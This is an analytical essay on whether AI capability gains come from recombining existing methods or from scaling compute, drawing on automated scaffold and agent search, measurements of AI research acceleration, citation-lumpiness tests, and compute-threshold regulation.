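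Each search ran for only 25 to 30 rounds. In the search on small visual puzzles, the third round produced a scaffold that writes several answers, refines them and combines the best. Many later designs built on it. The final design combined ideas about feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well when first tried.

| Test | Best hand-designed scaffold | Best scaffold found |
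|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 |

Hu and colleagues suspect the gains were smaller on the last two tests because GPT-3.5 lacked the necessary knowledge, which no scaffold could supply. The best mathematics scaffold also raised accuracy on a different set of mathematics problems from 43.6 to 69.5 percent. The top three mathematics scaffolds improved reading scores somewhat but brought no clear gain on MMLU. When the researchers ran three puzzle scaffolds on the stronger Claude Sonnet, one scored 48.3 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for the best hand-designed method, and the other two only matched the hand-designed method.

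The search rewarded accuracy regardless of how much compute a scaffold used. Scaffolds that write and combine several answers use more compute per question, which may account for part of the gain.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to whole programs in *AlphaEvolve*. Their Google DeepMind system gives a language model a program from the archive, along with other good ones and their scores. The model proposes an edit, an evaluator runs the edited program, and the result goes into the archive. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the system uses a fast model to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate better ideas.

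AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Google also used it to speed up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on.

AlphaEvolve is also good evidence that scaling improves the search. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples and did no better with larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and improves as the underlying model does. With so few samples, Novikov and colleagues could use about 100 hours of computing to test each one. But the strongest models may not be essential. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a paper on an open-source system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks,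 although the two systems' budgets were not matched.

AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the answer, and people have to write that program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

In the search by Hu and colleagues, the agent that wrote the scaffolds never changed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a coding agent rewrite itself. The original Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests its changes on a benchmark instead.

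The language model stays frozen, and the agent can edit only the code around it. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The parent studies records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent then tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on SWE-bench Verified the best agents get another 140.

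After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The agent had learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole ones, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without two of its features. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off. Without an archive, one bad edit made later improvements harder.

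The scaffold transferred fairly well:

- With o3-mini in place of the original model, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 to 33 percent.
- With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 19 to 59.5 percent.
- The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.
- The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.

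These gains look large partly because the starting scaffold was deliberately basic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8 percent on the full benchmark with the hand-written mini-SWE-agent. Although the 59.5 percent covers only 200 tasks, two weeks of automated search seem to have improved only a little on a simple human design. Choosing the best agent by its results on a small sample can also inflate its score. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7 percent on the full set.

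In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Later systems change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by estimating how productive their descendants will be, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that newer systems, such as Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

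The 2026 benchmark results suggest that automatic improvement helps most when the starting system is weak. In the MemoHarness experiments, it raised the weaker model's score by 23 points and the stronger model's by 8.

Language models now also search for neural network designs. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that starts with about 150 notes from 100 papers and looks for better linear-attention layers. Its best design beat DeltaNet, an older human design, by about one point, nearly three times the 0.34-point lead of Mamba2, another human design. The system explored candidates on networks of about 20 million parameters, which reduces the compute needed for testing but depends on good small designs also being good large ones.

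### Whether ideas or experiments are the limit

A better generator of ideas should speed up progress on the same hardware if good ideas are scarce, but if the limit is how many experiments can be run, the extra proposals will just wait to be tested.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100 processors would also have allowed about half. Nine needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On these figures, ideas seem to have been scarcer than compute for much of the past.

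But the compute used for the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median compute used for these innovations will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Barnett notes that researchers might manage with less if they had to, so the trend does not prove that innovations require more compute than they used to.

The estimates also omit failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. For the Evolved Transformer, for example, counting only the training of the winning design would miss the equivalent of about 3,300 full runs.

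A formula helps show how far better AI could speed up research if other inputs stay scarce. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of complementary tasks with a fixed budget. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the speed-up over research done entirely by people is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (g/√C + 1 − g)²

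Here g is the share of tasks that AI does, and C is how many times more cheaply it does them than people. If AI does half the tasks a hundred times more cheaply, research goes 3.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that half for free, research would go only 4 times as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks a hundred times more cheaply, research goes almost 28 times as fast. The share of tasks AI does therefore matters more than how cheaply it does a few of them. Training runs that AI can't make cheaper would limit the speedup in the same way as tasks that only people can do.

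The limit is lower if research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Thomas Kwa made a similar argument in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. If half of the work is not coding, and every project needs both kinds of work, even unlimited coding speed can only double the output. Kwa notes that others at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, disagree with the post's assumptions and conclusion.

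### Measured acceleration in the laboratories

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

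This is evidence against a hard limit on experiments, at least so far. But the estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI assistance runs on compute, so scaling could still be part of the cause even if larger training runs are not. A doubling is also below most of the limits in Jones's formula.

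In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

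Seven weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both accounts could be true if AI was speeding up model releases but had not yet changed the trend in the index. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while the later remark comes from an interview.

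More research activity need not mean faster progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks agent use, lines of code changed and the number of experiments separately from its capability index. Those three measures of activity could all rise sharply while the index stayed on its previous trend.

### If compute can buy combinations

More compute can improve a search by allowing more proposals, longer tests and a stronger model to make the proposals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Recombination should therefore improve with compute, which weakens the contrast between recombination and scaling. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's final scaffold is a new arrangement around an unchanged model, but finding it took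 two weeks of running language models.

The contrast remains, because finding a design takes compute but copying it takes very little. A developer who adopts a published scaffold can get the gain without running the search. Whoever runs the search has to use the result a great deal to recover the compute. The Evolved Transformer saves about 29 percent of the compute of a base-sized training run, so it would have to replace roughly 11,000 such runs to save as much compute as its search used. A few very large runs could also save that much, but only if the percentage saving holds at that size.

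Gains that vanish at larger scale would therefore be strong evidence against the idea that compute can be used to find useful combinations. The evidence so far is mixed. The Evolved Transformer kept its compute advantage up to 210 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When Zhao and colleagues tested human-designed changes, the promising ones ranked differently at 3 billion parameters than at 1.2 billion, so searches on much smaller networks may often select designs that aren't the best at larger scale. A convincing test would train the best designs from a search that used little compute at several larger sizes and compare them with equally carefully tuned human designs.

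A tenfold increase in trials that barely improved the best result would also count against the idea. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving their agent. For scaffolds, the gain should remain when the hand-designed alternative uses the same compute per answer, since otherwise it could come simply from making more attempts.

The hardest problem may be judging the combinations that a search proposes. Nearly all these successes are in coding, mathematics and other work that a program can score quickly. General capability also includes tasks where a good result is hard to recognise or takes months to appear, and more compute won't help a search if there is no way to measure which of its proposals are better.

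## What the answer implies for forecasts

A forecaster who extends today's trends assumes that their causes will continue. That assumption is less safe if a new combination of existing components could bring a large gain without more compute.

### The argument for a sudden gain

The case for a surprise has three premises:

- The parts needed for general capability already exist.
- Combinations of those parts are cheap to try.
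- The right combination would bring a large gain on hardware that developers already have.

Nobody can confirm that all the parts exist until someone builds a general system out of them. Several well-known researchers who expect a breakthrough believe instead that current systems lack some basic ability. If they are right, developers could try every arrangement of today's parts and still fail.

There is better evidence that trying a combination takes little compute. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this point to Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). AlexNet needed two graphics processors, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which Sutskever equates to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer won people over only because it kept working at ever higher levels of compute, so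 a small laboratory with 50 ideas might not be able to tell which one is the next transformer. Sutskever replied that Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, had enough compute to convince itself and others, partly because its rivals use much of theirs to serve customers.

Patel's objection seems stronger, at least for model designs. Zhao and colleagues found in their tests that promising changes to the transformer ranked differently in larger models, so judging a combination can take a lot of compute even when trying it takes little.

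One objection to the premise about a large gain is that somebody would already have found it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes answers with inventions that could have come many years sooner, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Byrnes also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that remained unproven in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. These examples show that valuable ideas can stay hidden for a long time. But nobody spent billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases, as companies do on AI. The transformer's own advantage also came mostly with scale.

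### The argument for following compute

The opposing argument starts from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on 70 years of AI research. As a guide to forecasting, it needs these premises:

- General methods that use more compute keep beating methods that rely on human knowledge.
- Compute will keep growing.
- Current methods will keep turning compute into capability.

Sutton supports the claim about general methods with a pattern that recurs across fields. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. A method that relies on search or learning later overtakes the system by using far more compute. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in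 the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

In all these examples, the losing approach was hand-coded knowledge, which is different from recombination. Many of the winning approaches were themselves new combinations, such as search with self-play in Go. A commenter on a 2026 essay at Econlib, an economics site, similarly argued that calling for better learning algorithms doesn't refute Sutton. The history mainly suggests looking for combinations that can use more compute, such as the transformer.

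Sutton expected compute to grow because each calculation keeps getting cheaper. But training compute has recently grown much faster than compute per dollar, so most of the growth has come from higher spending. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, and the Econlib essay also cites limits on energy and data. Epoch AI's view is that the recent trend could feasibly continue through 2030, so the premise that compute will keep growing looks reasonable for a few years.

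Sutton's essay does not claim that current methods will keep working. Even if Sutton is right, they might not, because a different general method might outperform them. The Econlib essay describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which more scale improves average performance but leaves confident errors in unexpected places. If the model is right, compute and benchmark scores could both rise while systems stayed too unreliable for much routine work.

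### Researchers who think something is missing

Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025. He describes the next period as another age of research, but with big computers. He doubts that 100 times more scale would transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people do. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, so the common headline that he thinks scaling has stopped working is wrong. The large gains of 2026 are compatible with his view, though they make it less urgent to find out what is missing.

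Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, both think language models are the wrong route to general AI. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first general systems may still use deep learning, but not in the form of language models, while Marcus expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Marcus's position is therefore closer to recombination, if that other ingredient already exists.

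Byrnes goes much further, arguing that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that language models make up for lacking it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. The main evidence is the human brain, whose cortex consists of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and people invented farming and rockets without any change to its design. Byrnes guesses that an AI based on the same principles would need about as much hardware as one gaming computer, even for training. Getting from a system that looks irrelevant to one far beyond human ability might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Byrnes expects this to happen in "probably 5 to 25 years", but stresses that nobody knows.

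The brain shows that some efficient learning method is possible, but not that people can find it quickly or that it will work well as soon as they do. A reply to Byrnes points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research to develop. It also predicts that weak versions of any new method will appear first, probably mixed with language models and running on large clusters. Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain ordinary research tools already looks doubtful, given METR's evidence that they are speeding up AI research.

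None of these four positions includes the claim that today's parts are enough. If Byrnes is right, a huge gain could come without more compute, but it would come from a discovery about learning. Doubting scaling doesn't by itself make these researchers supporters of the case for recombination.

### Large advances or many small ones

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed about it since the late 2000s. Yudkowsky thinks a single team could find a large advance and leave everyone else far behind. Hanson thinks most of the value in innovation comes from small improvements spread across many teams.

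In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explains that warning time depends on whether human-level AI needs one discovery or many. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving is about 1 in 200 every year, including next year. If it depends on many discoveries, an early arrival requires nearly all of them to come early.

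Dividing the same average wait among even a few successive steps makes early success much less likely. With one discovery and an average wait of 200 years, the chance of success within 20 years is 9.5 percent. With four discoveries that have to come one after another, each with an average wait of 50 years, the chance is less than 0.1 percent.

Hanson thought at the time that human-level AI was at least a century away. Progress since then has been much faster than that forecast suggested, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because fast progress can come from many small gains as well as from a few large ones.

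Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go only by playing against itself and soon surpassed programs that had started from human games. Hanson replied that one such advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change estimates of how often they happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He accepted that the earlier AlphaGo was a large single advance, but AI Impacts records the view that it was no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

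### Hanson's citation test

In 2018 Hanson proposed a way to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. If it is, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Someone could check this by comparing how citations are distributed among recent machine learning papers and among papers in other fields.

The test relies on a finding by Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*. Raw citation counts vary greatly between fields. A paper with 100 citations is about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. They therefore divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year:

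relative citations = citations ÷ average citations in the same field and year

On this scale, an aerospace paper with 20 citations scores 3.54, while a developmental biology paper with 100 scores 2.58. Scores in the 14 fields studied followed nearly the same lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of the score has a normal distribution, with a variance (σ²) of about 1.3.

On such a curve, the top 1 percent of papers receive about 12 percent of all citations. If σ² were 3, they would receive about 28 percent. Hanson predicts that recent machine learning looks much like the first case. The original study can't confirm this, because its only computing field was cybernetics, with 704 papers from 1999.

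Later work found more variation between fields. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, took the top 10 percent of papers across 184 fields. If the curves were identical, about 10 percent of each field's papers would be in this group. The real share ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in the science of paper and wood. It was below 9 or above 11 percent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The match was better without uncited papers, but much worse when Waltman and colleagues counted only three years of citations, which is a problem for any test of recent AI research.

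*Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, describes a partial fix from 2012. Radicchi and Castellano got nearly all fields to match by also raising the scores to a power estimated from the data. But this changes how spread out the scores are, so if fields need different powers, some are lumpier than others, at least in their citations.

Even with a reliable baseline, a normal result for AI would be hard to interpret. One possible reason, which Hanson mentions but thinks unlikely, is that citations depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. The best paper of the year would then get the most citations whether it was a revolution or a minor improvement, and every field would produce a similar curve.

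Citations also miss methods that companies keep to themselves. Sutskever told Patel that not all machine learning ideas are now open for discussion, and declined to describe one. The dispute is also partly about an advance that hasn't happened yet. The improvements that led to the atomic bomb produced no nuclear explosion until the last ones were in place, so the record up to that point would have looked smooth.

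Nobody appears to have published the comparison that Hanson proposed, but three studies come near it:

- Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024. They compared five branches of AI with one another, but not with other sciences.
- *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) reports that a few papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, stood exceptionally far above the rest from 2014 to 2017. Their lead shrank after 2020. The conference was much smaller in the early period, so a few famous papers had more influence on its figures.
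- *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found roughly the lognormal curve that Hanson would expect, although seven papers had more than 1,000 citations each after five years. These papers are about computer systems, not machine learning.

### An estimate from elapsed time

Alexander estimates how soon the next big advance might come from a single number, the years since the last comparable one. Call this number t, and call the remaining wait T. The rule, which Alexander calls Lindy's Law, treats today as a random moment in the gap between the two advances. The share of the gap that has already passed, t ÷ (t + T), is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait is no longer than x years if that share is at least t ÷ (t + x), so:

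chance of another advance within x years = 1 − t ÷ (t + x) = x ÷ (t + x)

The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25 percent chance (3 ÷ 12) of an equally large advance within three years. The table shows how much the answer depends on what counts as comparable. All three dates come from Alexander's list of landmarks, though Alexander calculates estimates only for the first two.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
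|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Reasoning training (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |

Alexander uses the estimate against people who dismiss AI risk because they think language models can't become general. He argues that even if they are right, a replacement could arrive within a few years. That modest conclusion holds up well, but the 25 percent estimate depends on several assumptions.

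The rule assumes that nothing is known except the elapsed time. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given a 75 percent chance of an equally large advance within three years. None came, unless GPT-3 counts. The rule also assumes that another such advance will eventually arrive.

It also doesn't account for changes in research effort. Alexander thinks the real wait will probably be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI systems are starting to contribute. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* gives a reason to expect a longer wait. The average numbers of citations and co-authors in AI papers rose between 1983 and 2023, which suggests that researchers need more accumulated knowledge to make progress.

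An advance as large as the transformer might also fall short of general capability. Suppose such advances arrive at random, once every nine years on average. The chance of at least one within three years is about 28 percent, close to Alexander's figure, but the chance of at least two is only about 4.5 percent. Someone who thinks two separate ingredients are missing should therefore expect a much longer wait.

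### Whether past combinations changed the trend

METR's time horizon is one of the longest-running measures of what AI systems can do. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's first study of it, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. Developers added RLHF, tools and the first reasoning training during those years, but a single steady trend still fitted the whole period fairly well.

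The trend has since become steeper. At the old pace, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that public models had reached up to 27 hours, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the newer figures come from a harder set of tasks, but the gap is large. In February 2026, Ge proposed an alternative to exponential growth in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, but the later measurements show no sign of a slowdown.

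The faster growth followed the first reasoning models of September 2024, so that combination may well have changed the trend. But developers also scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly over the same period, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance with research. The time horizon can't be used to separate these causes. It also can't be used to measure the effect of the transformer, because the oldest model in the series, GPT-2, was already a transformer.

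A smooth trend is also compatible with large contributions from recombination. Alexander suggests that new designs have mattered mainly because they let scaling continue once an older design could no longer use more compute efficiently. Without RLHF and reasoning training, the trend might have flattened. If so, extrapolating the trend could work even though its cause keeps changing, as long as the next combination arrives before progress slows.

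Rapid growth also makes a sudden gain harder to notice. If a new combination of components quadrupled the time horizon overnight, that would equal 14 months of progress at the old pace but only about 7 months at the current one. Because major releases are a few months apart, forecasters might take the result for a good model slightly ahead of the trend.

### Warning time, small developers and compute rules

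The views lead to very different expectations:

| View | Warning time | Small developers | Rules based on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute leads progress | Years, from budgets and construction | Follow the largest laboratories | Cover the most capable models |
| Many small combinations (Hanson) | Years of visible, gradual gains | Contribute improvements but rarely get far ahead | Gradually miss more capable models |
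| A new method that laboratories then scale up (Alexander) | Months to a few years | Could find the method, but need money to exploit it | Cover the large versions but miss the early ones |
| A simple core of intelligence (Byrnes) | Zero to two years | Tens of thousands could build it | Miss it almost entirely |

Warning time depends heavily on how much spare compute is available when a new method starts to work. The reply to Byrnes uses Go programs to estimate that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best humans takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If the method first reaches the skilled level in the largest training run anyone can afford, and compute grows fivefold a year, going far beyond the best humans takes roughly another two to three and a half years. If it reaches the skilled level on ten processors, compute would not slow its growth, because a company could rent 3,000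 and finish within weeks.

Small developers would gain less from a discovery than its low cost suggests. Large laboratories could copy it cheaply once it became known and run it at a scale its inventors couldn't match. That scale would matter a great deal if design and compute are complements, as the transformer's history suggests. A small developer could stay ahead only if it kept the method secret or if the method needed so little compute that extra hardware hardly helped. Byrnes expects something close to the second case.

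Rules based on training compute work best if progress comes mainly from scaling. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the training compute of the leading language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of the Californian one.

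Ordinary improvements also weaken such thresholds, but more slowly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, well under California's limit. Better scaffolds and patchwork AGI pose a different problem, because they can add capability without any new training run. A compute rule would still apply to the large models inside such a system, but connecting them in a more capable way would not trigger it. Regulators would have to test the whole system to detect the added capability.
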